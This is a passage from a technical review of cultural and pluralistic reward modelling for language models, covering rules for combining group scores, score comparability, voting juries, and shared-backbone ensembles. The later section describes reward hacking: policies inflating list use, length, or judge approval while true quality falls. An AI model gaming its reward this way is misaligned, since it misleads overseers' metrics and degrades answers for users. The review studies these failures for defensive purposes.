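A null result could mean either that people have no personal tastes or that the method cannot find them. To test the method, Eldagla and colleagues applied it to 60 simulated people with known likes and dislikes, who supplied about 240 pairs each. At least two people disagreed about the better answer in 37% of the distinct pairs. On one test split, a single direction shared by everyone predicted the preferred answer 52% of the time, while each person's own direction predicted it 91% of the time. This shows that the method can find strong and consistent tastes. The simulation was easier than real life because it left out pairs where a person had almost no preference, and its labels contained no mistakes.

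A second control used real PRISM answers with an artificial preference added. Eldagla and colleagues picked a direction in the hidden state and divided people into two groups, one that liked answers further along it and one that disliked them. They changed the hidden-state differences between preferred and rejected answers to match each group's assigned preference. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy was 54% without the added preference and 83% with it. Personal directions reached 88%, and a single direction for everybody reached 57%.

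This resembles two cultures with opposite values, and it shows that 15 pairs per person can be enough. But the added preference was very strong. Even at the weaker of the two reported strengths, it was half as long as a typical difference between two answers, so it made up about 20% of the squared length of the altered difference. An average direction in the 4,096-dimensional hidden state would account for about 0.02%. A real preference for, say, a more respectful tone could be far weaker than the added one and still matter to the person who has it.

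Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their controls cannot rule out weaker preferences, or preferences that the hidden state encodes in some other way. They also tested only one backbone, a frozen eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, personal heads on a pooled model's backbone gained almost nothing, even though the simulated people differed. Eldagla and colleagues' null result might therefore come from a backbone whose training had already discarded the relevant differences.

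### Individuals and countries

None of these experiments gives a country its own part, but a null result for individuals is still relevant to countries, because country differences are also differences between individuals. If Brazilians and Indians reliably wanted different answers, a good enough personal term would capture the difference. A perfect personal reward would be at least as accurate as a perfect country reward, since knowing who someone is includes knowing their country.

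A personal term has to be learned from one person's 225 pairs, while 40 people from one country would supply 9,000 pairs for a single set of country weights. That much data might reveal a difference too small to learn from one person. The Community Alignment test also used only English, so it probably left out many of the people whose preferences differ most from those of English speakers.

A developer could adapt the check with two random halves to countries by fitting one direction to Brazilian annotators and another to Indian ones, then testing whether each predicts its own country's choices better. Eldagla and colleagues did not split people by country. In the closest group-level comparison, Goyal and colleagues found that separate models for 15 subreddits barely improved on a single model for all of them. Their models predicted votes on comments, and members of different subreddits may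 differ less in taste than people in different countries do.

### Answers that are too alike

The candidate answers may also be too similar to reveal how people's preferences differ. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes to a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, people's choices can't reveal this difference, however many people label them.

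In a test of 21 language models on everyday prompts, almost all the English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. These answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model independently wrote four answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer that reflected traditional values, and only 30% contained one that reflected "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first.

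If two answers are equally secular, a group's weight on that feature cannot affect which one scores higher. Suppose that knowing a person's country raises accuracy from 50% to 70% on choices that include a traditional answer, and makes no difference to other choices. Overall accuracy then rises by 3 points if 15% of choices include a traditional answer, and by 12 points if 60% do.

PRISM probably has this problem. The first answers in each conversation come from several models, but all the later ones come from the model the participant preferred at the start, so they are likely to be even more alike. If personal or country parts bring only a small gain on PRISM, the reason may therefore be that its answers are similar, more than that its participants have similar preferences.

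Zhang and colleagues call their remedy negatively correlated sampling. They ask one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". Once the set has one kind of answer, another of that kind becomes less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

They used this method to build Community Alignment. Its annotators had more varied answers to choose from than PRISM's participants did, and each supplied far more labels. The personal terms still did not help, and this result is harder to attribute to similar answers or too few labels per person.

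People may choose less consistently than the survey of 15,000 suggests. Zhang and colleagues scored each traditional choice as 0, each balanced one as 0.5 and each secular one as 1, then averaged each participant's scores. They scored choices between survival and self-expression the same way. Each participant saw 20 prompts, about seven of which would have concerned each dimension. Someone who chose at random among the three prepared answers would average 0.5, give or take about 0.15. A population of such people would spread across all four quadrants, much as the real participants did, even though nobody in it had a lasting preference.

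Real choices are surely not random, but the spread alone doesn't show how much of the variation persists from one prompt to the next. A personal reward can predict only the part that persists. Country averages contain much less of the variation that doesn't persist, which is another reason to test countries directly.

### One model trained on cultural labels

A developer can also teach a reward model about culture without giving any group its own part. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model for 19 cultures, sharing every parameter and naming the culture in the input.

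Yuan and colleagues started from 1,629 written cultural norms and had language models turn them into 4,192 social scenarios that imply the norm without stating it. One scenario describes a farewell party at a German workplace, where the norm is to open a gift on receiving it. Several language models responded to each scenario, and an AI judge that could see the norm rated the responses from 1 to 5. They converted these ratings into preference pairs and trained the reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

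The researchers tested it by having language models write 16 answers to each question, from which each reward model picked the best. NormCompass is their own set of 222 questions, scored from 1 to 5, and CultureForest is a separate benchmark.

| Reward model that picks the answer | Parameters | NormCompass | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | – | 3.60 | 56.93 |
| Skywork Reward V2 (Qwen3) | 4B | 3.71 | 55.37 |
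| QRM | 27B | 3.80 | 56.23 |
| INF-ORM | 70B | 3.83 | 55.44 |
| CRISP | 0.6B | 3.87 | 58.89 |
| CRISP | 4B | 3.92 | 60.23 |

The general reward models did worse than random choice on CultureForest, even though some are much larger than CRISP. In the German example, they gave a higher score to politely thanking everyone and leaving the gift for later, while CRISP gave a higher score to opening it at the party. CRISP beat the best general model by only 0.09 points on NormCompass, but its lead on CultureForest was four points.

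Training with CRISP also improved policies, though less consistently. It raised Qwen3-4B's NormCompass score from 3.27 to 3.69, compared with 3.52 for training with the 4B Skywork model. On CultureForest, Qwen3-4B rose from 56.2 to 57.6 with CRISP but fell to 24.0 with Skywork. Malformed answers may explain part of that fall, since Yuan and colleagues blame them for a much smaller drop in another run. CRISP alone did not improve the larger Qwen3-8B's score on CultureForest.

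These results show that CRISP has learned to recognise answers that follow a written norm, but not that members of the 19 cultures prefer those answers, because an AI judge supplied the labels. The same judge also scored NormCompass. The judge agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, but the annotators were rating cultural appropriateness, not which answer they would like to receive. A German who finds it awkward to open gifts in public would count as wrong because that preference departs from the written norm.

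*Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026) used human judgments for a similar model that scores images. The data consists of 3,323 pairs of AI-generated images, with prompts covering ten countries. Both images in a pair were made for the same prompt, such as a festival in Japan or a meal in Brazil, and people rated how well each one fitted the culture. The model is a small vision-language model adapted with LoRA. The same instruction comes before every prompt and tells the model to look for details such as ritual objects and table manners.

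It picked the preferred image 83.5% of the time, compared with 76.8% for VQAScore, a general measure of how well an image fits its prompt, and 72.5% for GPT-4o. The test set contains only about 500 pairs, but a gap of nearly seven points is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the gap may come from training on the same kind of data as the test, because Chang and Chen did not tune the other methods to that data. They also removed about 9% of the pairs because people's ratings of the two images were too close, so the test leaves out the cases where cultural judgments are least clear.

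Both studies compare a culturally trained model with general ones, so their gains support collecting cultural data but not giving each culture its own parameters. Nobody seems to have trained a model like CRISP and a set of group parts on the same labels. This would be a harder test for the group parts than the usual comparison with a pooled model, because CRISP already takes the culture's name as input and can adjust its scores to it.

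## How are several cultural scores combined into one reward?

A policy trained for every country needs a single reward that combines all the groups' scores, while serving one culture at a time requires only that culture's score.

The choice of rule matters because training exaggerates small differences in reward. Under the standard objective, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 0.05, a reward lead of a sixth of a point over another answer multiplies the odds between them by 28. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, also warns that policy training may amplify any bias in the learned reward.

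### Rules for combining scores

Suppose three groups have scored three answers to the same prompt.

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.83 | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.33 | 0 | 4 |

The mean picks A, the favourite of two groups. The minimum picks B, which no group puts first but every group scores at 1.5 or more. The maximum picks C, which group 3 likes very much and the others score at zero.

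The mean is a weighted sum with equal weights. If r₁ to r_N are the groups' scores and the weights w₁ to w_N add up to one, the weighted sum is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N·r_N

Suppose groups 1 and 2 equally split the weight not given to group 3. A has the highest weighted sum when group 3's weight is below 0.40, B when it is between 0.40 and about 0.44, and C when it is higher. A weighted sum therefore picks the compromise, B, only within a narrow range of weights.

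Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a more general formula, the weighted p-norm:

(w₁r₁^p + w₂r₂^p + … + w_N·r_N^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

At p = 1 this is the weighted sum, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. With equal weights, B ranks above A when p is below about 0.82. As p approaches 0, the formula ranks answers by the product of their scores, which is 6 for B and 0 for the other two.

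*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) used the mean, the minimum and the product of the scores predicted for each person to choose among candidate texts. A human experiment with three such rules found no clear difference between them, perhaps because even the mean tended to raise the lowest scores. The choice of rule matters most when groups want very different things.

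The p-norm also needs scores of zero or more. Xiong and Singh tried replacing negative scores with zero, and the resulting policies usually ended up much further from their targets than those from their own method. They suspect that training gets no signal for improving a score once it is below zero. Chanwoo Park and colleagues proposed a formula in 2024 that accepts negative scores:

(1/α) · log[(e^(αr₁) + e^(αr₂) + … + e^(αr_N)) / N]

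The combined reward approaches the minimum score when α is very negative, the mean when α is near zero, and the maximum when α is very large and positive. In the example, setting α = −1 leads to choosing B, and setting α = 1 leads to choosing C.

All these rules fix the weights before training. Adaptive weighting changes them during training so that badly served groups count for more. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, keep a running record h_g of each group's reward, which lies between 0 and 1:

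new h_g = 0.8 · old h_g + 0.2 · (group g's average reward in the latest batch)

w_g = exp((1 − h_g)/0.1) / (the sum of this expression over all groups)

Three groups with records of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 get weights of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. The method then uses a variant of Park's formula with w_g in place of α. Because the weights and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the result is close to an ordinary weighted sum.

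### Each answer, or the average over many?

A developer can apply a rule to each answer separately, or to each group's average score across all the policy's answers. The two approaches can favour different policies. A policy that always gives answer B guarantees every group a score of at least 1.5. If it gives B eight times in nine and C otherwise, every group averages 1.78. This raises the minimum average, but groups 1 and 2 sometimes get an answer they score at zero.

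In Xiong and Singh's framework, each group requires the p-norm of its average scores to reach a certain level, and the method looks for a policy that comes as close as possible to meeting every group's requirement. In each round, it shifts weight towards the scores that fall short, then solves an ordinary weighted-sum problem. If the developer already has one policy for each score, this takes no new training, because multiplying those policies' probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, gives the best policy for the weighted sum.

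They tested it with scores for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and with two invented groups that combined those scores differently. In seven of ten settings, their method came closer to both groups' requirements than a rule based on the minimum. The test shows that the computation works, but the test included no cultural preferences.

### Why separately trained scores are not comparable

The example treats a 3 from one group as equal to a 3 from another, which is unjustified when the groups' reward models are trained separately. Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so a group's model could add 5 to every answer's score on one prompt and subtract 2 on another without changing any predicted preference.

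The arbitrary constant does no harm with a single reward model, because a developer needs only the order of the answers to pick the best one (*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, 2024). When several models are combined, the constant can decide which answer wins. The table shows the winner under each rule after a change to group 3's scores.

| Rule | Original scores | Group 3's scores tripled | 5 added to group 3's scores |
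|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | A | C | A |
| Minimum | B | B | A |
| Maximum | C | C | C |
| Product | B | B | A |

Adding 5 to group 3's scores raises the mean of every answer by the same amount, so A still wins. Under the minimum, group 3 no longer has any influence, because its lowest score is now 5 and the other groups never score above 3. The minimum then picks A, the answer that group 3 likes least. A rule meant to protect the worst-off group can therefore ignore that group because training happened to add a constant to its scores.

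Tripling the scores raises the predicted rate at which group 3's labellers prefer C to B from 92% to 99.9%, so the labels determine the scale. However, labellers may choose consistently because of clear instructions, careful work or similar backgrounds, not only because of strong feelings.

The amount of data affects the scale too. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) fits each person's weights with a penalty of half their squared length. Suppose the model has one weight, on formality, and 95% of the labels in each of two countries favour the more formal answer. If the answers in each pair differ by one unit of formality, the fitted weight with this penalty is about 2.9 for a country with 1,000 pairs and 1.8 for a country with 20. The countries have the same preferences, but the one with fewer pairs has about 60% as much influence on the mean.

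### Putting the scores on one scale

*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (2025) sorts assumptions about how groups' scores compare into levels of comparability. At one level, all groups' scores share a unit but not a zero, which is enough for a weighted sum. The minimum and maximum also need a common zero. The product needs a meaningful zero for each group but no common unit, since tripling one group's scores triples every product. The paper warns that people often assume full comparability without realising it.

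Developers can make scores more comparable in several ways, each of which involves a judgment about what counts as equal. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) makes a similar point about economics, where the most widely studied ways of combining people's preferences differ only in the unit they implicitly use.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) removes the arbitrary constant by subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. It then takes the logarithm of the sigmoid of the difference, so further improvements to an already good answer count for less. Applying this across groups treats the reference answer as equally good for everyone, and the choice of reference can decide the result. In the example, taking the minimum selects whichever answer serves as the reference, because another answer can beat it only if every group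 prefers that answer, which never happens. Summing the transformed scores also selects the reference every time.

Another remedy is to standardise each group's scores by subtracting their mean over a set of answers and dividing by their standard deviation. This undoes the tripling and the added 5, so using the mean, minimum or maximum again selects the same answer as it did originally. However, standardising assumes that every group cares equally about the prompt. A group with scores of 0, 0.015 and 0.04 is almost indifferent, but its standardised scores would be identical to group 3's. A developer can instead calculate the standard deviation over many prompts, which assumes only that the groups care equally on average.

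Rescaling each group's scores to run from 0 to 1 has a different weakness. Adding one terrible answer can change which answer wins. With the original three answers, B still has the highest minimum score after rescaling. If the developer adds a fourth answer that group 3 scores at −10 and the other groups score at 0, A has the highest minimum instead, even though nobody wants the fourth answer.

Calibration can correct for differences in sample size. The developer multiplies each group's scores by a constant, chosen so that the predicted percentages match the choices in held-out data. This would raise the weight of 1.8 back towards 2.9. But a small group has few labels to hold out, and calibration cannot distinguish consistent choices from strong feelings. The developer can also replace each score with a predicted win rate, which is how often the group would prefer the answer to a random alternative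 from a common set. This puts every group's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but comparing them assumes that a 70% majority means the same in every group.

### Two experiments with countries

The most direct comparisons of these rules avoid the problem of scale because their rewards come from survey answers rather than Bradley–Terry models. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats each country in GlobalOpinionQA as a group. The system is federated, meaning that each group keeps its own data. A central server sends the policy's answers to the groups and receives only scores, which it combines into one reward.

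The policy was the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. It gave each answer option a probability in one task and ranked the options in another. Each country's reward measured how closely the output matched the answers predicted for that country by a small network similar to the one in Group Preference Optimization.

On the probability task, the rules often tied. When the reward was cosine similarity, for example, the mean, minimum, maximum and adaptive rules all gave the same average distance from countries' answers (0.05) and the same distance for the worst-served country (0.06). Some of the other results are hard to interpret because the published formulas define two of the rewards as distances, for which lower is better. If the server applied the rules to these distances as written, "maximum" would select the worst-served country's score and "minimum" the best-served one's.

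On the ranking task, the adaptive rule had the highest average score, 0.61, compared with 0.58 for the mean. The mean scored slightly higher for the worst-served country (0.47 against 0.45). The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's score for the worst-served country, but its table lists 0.61 as the average.

The later *APPA* experiments used three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. They added OpinionQA, a survey dataset covering demographic groups of Americans, such as Protestants, Republicans and Southerners. The table shows Gemma's score for the worst-served group. The tasks use different measures, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

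| Groups and task | Original model | After supervised fine-tuning | Mean | Minimum | Adaptive (APPA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, probabilities | 0.672 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| Countries, ranking | 0.434 | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| American groups, probabilities | 0.658 | 0.714 | 0.823 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| American groups, ranking | 0.255 | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |

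Srewa and colleagues report that APPA improves the worst-served group's score by up to 28% over training with the mean. The 28% comes from ranking by country, where the original model scored 0.434. Supervised fine-tuning on the most common answers lowered that to 0.329, and training with the mean recovered little of the loss, reaching 0.359. APPA reached 0.461, which is 6% above the original model. In the other three rows of the results table, APPA's lead over the mean is 2 to 4%.

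The minimum sometimes served the worst-served group better than APPA did, but it served the other groups worse on average. When Llama 3.2 3B ranked options for American groups, the worst-served group scored 0.294 with the minimum and 0.285 with APPA, while the average over all groups was 0.434 with the minimum and 0.499 with APPA. Both scores for the worst-served group are poor, since a random ranking of four options would average 0.25 on this measure.

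APPA also had a higher average score than the mean rule in most settings, including 0.861 against 0.839 on Gemma's probability task for countries. This is odd, because training with the mean rule directly optimizes the average. Some of the difference may be chance, as the tables give one figure per setting and no error bars. The adaptive weights probably have little effect by the end of training. With an average of 0.861 and a worst score of 0.843, the formula would give the worst-served country only about 1.2 times an average country's weight. The method also switches to the plain mean once the groups' rewards are similar enough.

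Both studies use only multiple-choice questions, which make compromise easy. When two countries disagree, a policy can give one option a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and come fairly close to both. It often cannot split a written answer about religion or family this way. Both studies also use the same network's predictions for training and testing, so the scores measure agreement with that network and not directly with people.

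### Voting on answers

Voting does not need a common scale, because each group's model only has to rank the answers. Adding a constant to a model's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change its ranking. Freedman proposes a "jury" of personal reward models, each with its own weights on shared features. For each user prompt, a language model writes several candidate answers, each model in the jury ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

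Freedman argues that developers should combine preferences explicitly, so that others can inspect, debate and change the method. Training one model on everybody's labels also combines their preferences, but implicitly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the resulting policy as optimising "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". Freedman cites a proof that ordinary RLHF combines labellers' preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer more points the higher each voter ranks it. A jury makes the rule explicit, and a developer can replace jurors or change the rule without retraining the language model.

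Rankings leave out how much better one answer is than another. In the example, groups 1 and 2 rank the answers A, B, C, and group 3 ranks them C, B, A. Borda count and plurality, which counts first choices, both pick A. Neither method takes into account that choosing B instead would lower the scores of groups 1 and 2 by one point each and raise group 3's score by one and a half.

Near-copies of an answer can also change the result of a vote. If the language model writes two slightly worse versions of B, which every group ranks just below B, the Borda winner changes from A to B (9 points against 8). A still wins under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices. Language models often write several similar answers, so Freedman prefers instant runoff.

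Freedman tested the jury on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-set weights on six moral concerns, such as care, authority and purity. Juries of 30 chose among ten answers to each of three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all jurors came from one century, four voting rules (plurality, Borda count, instant runoff and Copeland's method, which counts wins in head-to-head contests) produced the same winner in seven of nine cases. When jurors came from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, the mixed jury's winner was the 16th-century jury's favourite under plurality and instant runoff, but the 20th-century jury's favourite under Borda count and Copeland's method.

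The simulation is small, and Freedman does not draw general conclusions from it about when the voting rule matters. But it illustrates why the choice of rule would need more thought for a jury from several cultures than for a jury from one.

### Keeping several rewards

Another option is to keep several reward functions separate. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives each reward function a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the functions that score the first higher hold a share of the total weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. For example, if 70% of people prefer A to B, reward functions with 70% of the total weight should score A higher.

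The error is the average squared difference between the two shares. Halpern and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/ε reward functions are enough to achieve an error of ε, however many people there are. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard in general, even for a single prompt, so they build an approximate one step by step. They train each new reward model on the existing set's errors, then recalculate all the weights.

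The training data must include several judgments of each pair but need not record who made them, so nobody has to define cultural groups. Halpern and colleagues see this as an advantage because people with the same demographic profile can still disagree sharply. However, the need for several judgments per pair rules out PRISM in its original form.

On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single model that predicts everyone will prefer the same answer in a pair. If 70% of people prefer A, such a model has an error of at least 0.3² = 0.09. This comparison is weak because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict 70%. But a policy trained on the Bradley–Terry model would still learn to favour A for everyone, while a set of rewards can produce several policies. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several policies' answers, letting them pick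 a policy, or choosing one at random in proportion to its weight.

This approach fits the three-group example exactly, matching every pairwise share with two reward functions. One ranks the answers A, B, C and has a weight of two thirds, and the other ranks them C, B, A and has a weight of one third. Choosing between their policies at random with these weights would produce A two thirds of the time and C one third of the time, but never B, the compromise.

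Matching the pairwise preferences does not reveal the groups behind them. In the example, two thirds of people prefer A to B, A to C, and B to C. A different population would have the same shares if a third of its members ranked the answers A, B, C, and a sixth each ranked them A, C, B; B, A, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A third of this second population likes B best. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot distinguish the two populations, so a calibrated set may misrepresent people's favourite answers. They suggest asking people to rank more than two answers or pick the best of several.

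### Who sets the weights, and who counts as a group?

No formula can determine how much each group should count. If India and New Zealand get equal weight, one New Zealander counts for almost 300 Indians, but if weights are proportional to population, New Zealand has almost no influence. A developer could also weight countries by their number of users, which would favour places where the chatbot is already popular. Freedman warns that if developers choose the jury and the voting rule without enough transparency or public input, the results could seem democratically legitimate while being unrepresentative.

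The way cultures are divided into groups affects the result as much as the weights do. Groups 1 and 2 in the example give identical scores, so a developer might reasonably treat them as one culture. The mean scores then become 1.5 for A, 1.75 for B and 2 for C, so C wins instead of A. Splitting a culture into two groups doubles its influence on an equally weighted mean. B still has the highest minimum score, because duplicate groups do not change the minimum.

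The minimum has the opposite problem, since a single group can block an answer that everyone else likes. Group 3 could exploit this by exaggerating in its labels until its model scores both A and B at −1. The minimum would then pick C, which is group 3's favourite and the worst answer for the other two groups. A developer can limit this by setting a floor on scores or using a milder rule, such as a p-norm with p between 0 and 1. Some decisions may still justify a veto, for example when an answer would seriously insult one group.

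Random errors also affect the minimum more than the mean. Suppose ten groups would all score an answer at 1, but each estimated score has a standard error of 0.5. The mean of the ten estimates will be close to 1, while the lowest will average about 0.23. Small groups have the noisiest scores, so the minimum will often reflect an error in a small group's model, and a policy may learn to exploit such errors.

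Collecting more labels for those groups would help. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies welfare rules to label collection, dividing a limited budget for human feedback among simulated types of user. A developer who plans to use the lowest cultural score as the reward could spend the next part of the budget on the group whose scores are least certain.

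## What errors can a policy still exploit when the backbone is shared?

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score without giving answers that people prefer. A reward model learns from a fixed set of answers, but training moves the policy towards different ones, especially ones that the reward model overrates. Culture-specific parts that share a backbone can share its mistakes, so Brazil's part and Japan's may overrate some of the same answers, even if each also makes mistakes that the other doesn't.

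### One fault in every group's score

Suppose the better answers in a reward model's training data happened to contain more bulleted lists, so the shared weights add 0.8 to the score of any answer with a list. With each country's own weights included, the bonus is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. If people in all three countries are indifferent to lists, all three scores are wrong by similar amounts, and their mean, minimum and maximum all favour answers with lists.

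Partial pooling makes this problem worse, because pulling a small group's weights towards the shared ones also passes on the shared mistakes. A group can correct a shared bonus for lists only if its labels include enough pairs in which people rejected a list. Formatting cues can be very strong: stray brackets from a fault in LoRe's code were enough to identify nearly every rejected answer.

### Lessons from reward-model ensembles

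Most of the evidence on shared faults comes from ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models trained on the same labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much shared pretraining matters. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

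The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary held-out answers. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one model picked the best of many answers and the others scored its picks, models from other pretraining runs gave much lower scores than models from the same run did.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that summaries picked by a single reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models raised this to 87.3% when they had the same pretraining and 90% when they were pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same labels judged the comparisons, so human judges may have found smaller gains.

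Pretraining the reward models separately did not remove every fault. After training for helpfulness, the policy used a list format in about half of its answers, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was rewarded for summary quality, and contained far fewer numbers when it was rewarded for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers are far from their training data.

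Cultural adapters on one backbone resemble reward model ensembles whose members share pretraining, which gave less protection against reward hacking than ensembles of separately pretrained models. But the adapters learn from different people's labels, which may make their errors somewhat less alike than those of the ensemble members.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, studied a closer equivalent, several LoRA reward adapters on one backbone. Different random starting values did not make the adapters' disagreement a good guide to their errors, probably because the adapters were too alike. The researchers therefore added a training term that keeps the adapters' A matrices apart, and gave the policy a lower reward when the adapters disagreed:

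reward = mean score − β · (standard deviation of the scores − its average so far)

They report that this reduced reward hacking. However, keeping the A matrices apart may not be enough to make the scores differ, since *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* found relatively similar B matrices across adapters even when their A matrices differed. Adapters may still be a better choice than heads. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that an earlier comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads on a shared backbone.

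A developer can't apply this penalty directly to cultural adapters. Zhai and colleagues trained all their adapters to predict the same preferences, so any disagreement was a sign of error. Brazil's and Japan's adapters should disagree wherever Brazilians and Japanese people do, and a penalty would steer the policy away from answers the two cultures rate differently. The developer would need several adapters for each culture, and should penalise only disagreement between adapters for the same culture.

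### How many judges are fifty adapters worth?

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the value of judges whose errors are correlated. If J judges have equal error variance and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, averaging their scores is as good as averaging those of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In their tests, four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. With the same correlation, 50 cultural adapters would be worth 1.77 independent judges, and no number of adapters could be worth more than 1.8.

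The figure of 1.5 may be too low because Afrin and Shihab measured each model's errors against another reward model's scores, so any mistake by that model looks like an error shared by all four. The errors of cultural adapters could also be more or less correlated than these, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Agreement between judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge gives an answer one extra point, the answer may be one point better, or all the judges may be overrating it by one point. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish them. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that detecting shared error requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions.

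*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a failure even with judges from four model families. A small Qwen model was trained to solve school mathematics problems. Its reward was the average log-probability that four language models, including itself, gave to the answer "Yes" when evaluating its solution. Accuracy rose at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising. The judges were general language models with no training on preferences, but the result shows that separate pretraining does not by itself prevent a policy from exploiting its judges.

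Averaging does reduce independent errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the loss from imperfect rewards falls as 1/√n when n unbiased reward models are combined, but the guarantee does not cover errors the models share. In another of Afrin and Shihab's tests, five reward models together picked correct mathematics answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models on average. No other rule for combining the scores, including the minimum, clearly beat the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues also found the minimum generally worse.

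### Do scores follow cultural content?

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for faults that matter particularly for culture. Its benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 prompts in Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. It covers four domains: everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language (such as idioms). Each language stands for a culture, so "Arabic" combines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan.

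For each prompt, a reward model has to pick the one suitable answer out of four. Language models wrote the suitable answers using reference material on the culture, and wrote the others using material on a different culture. The best judge was Qwen3-235B, a generative judge (a language model that writes out its verdict), which was right 76.5% of the time. The best conventional reward model, with a reward head, reached 73.0%. The models did best on safety and worst on values.

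CARB mainly tests whether a judge recognises how a culture is described in the reference material, which may differ from what members of that culture want from a chatbot. The paper reports over 80% agreement in the human checks, but its appendix gives 72% for suitable answers and 81% for unsuitable ones.

To find out what the scores respond to, Zhang, Chen and colleagues changed 100 suitable answers from each of three cultures (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish) in four ways:

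- They changed the cultural content but kept the culture's name, for example by writing that Chinese people value individualism instead of collectivism.
- They removed the culture's name, so "Chinese people" became "people".
- They translated the answer into another language.
- They rephrased it without changing its meaning.

A good judge's score should change most when the cultural content changes. Only one of the five conventional reward models and two of the five generative judges behaved this way. The others responded more to surface changes. The paper shows the size of the effects only in charts.

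Some of these responses may be reasonable. The researchers acknowledge that removing the culture's name can make an answer less clear, and most people who ask a question in Chinese would not want an answer in Spanish. Rephrasing gives a judge the least reason to lower its score, and it had the smallest effect.

A further test compared scores for the same answer in ten languages. A reward model built on Qwen was most consistent when the prompt was in Chinese, while models built on Llama and Gemma favoured English. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suspect that these biases come from the languages in the pretraining data. If so, every culture-specific component on a shared backbone could inherit the same bias, though the study did not test such components.

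### Does a high CARB score lead to better answers?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether a reward model's rank on CARB predicts how well it chooses answers in practice. They had 20 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers, using four language models and three cultural tests, then ranked the reward models by the quality of their picks. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders, ranged from 0.34 to 0.83. For M-RewardBench, a translated benchmark of general abilities, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.41.

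This comparison has a serious problem. The appendix tables for CARB and M-RewardBench give different ranks for the answers picked by the same reward models, though those ranks should not depend on the benchmark. The table below gives average correlations over the 12 combinations of language model and test, recalculated by applying each set of ranks to both benchmarks.

| Ranks of the picked answers | CARB | M-RewardBench |
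|---|---|---|
| From the CARB table | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| From the M-RewardBench table | 0.16 | 0.27 |

CARB is therefore the better predictor only if its own table has the correct ranks.

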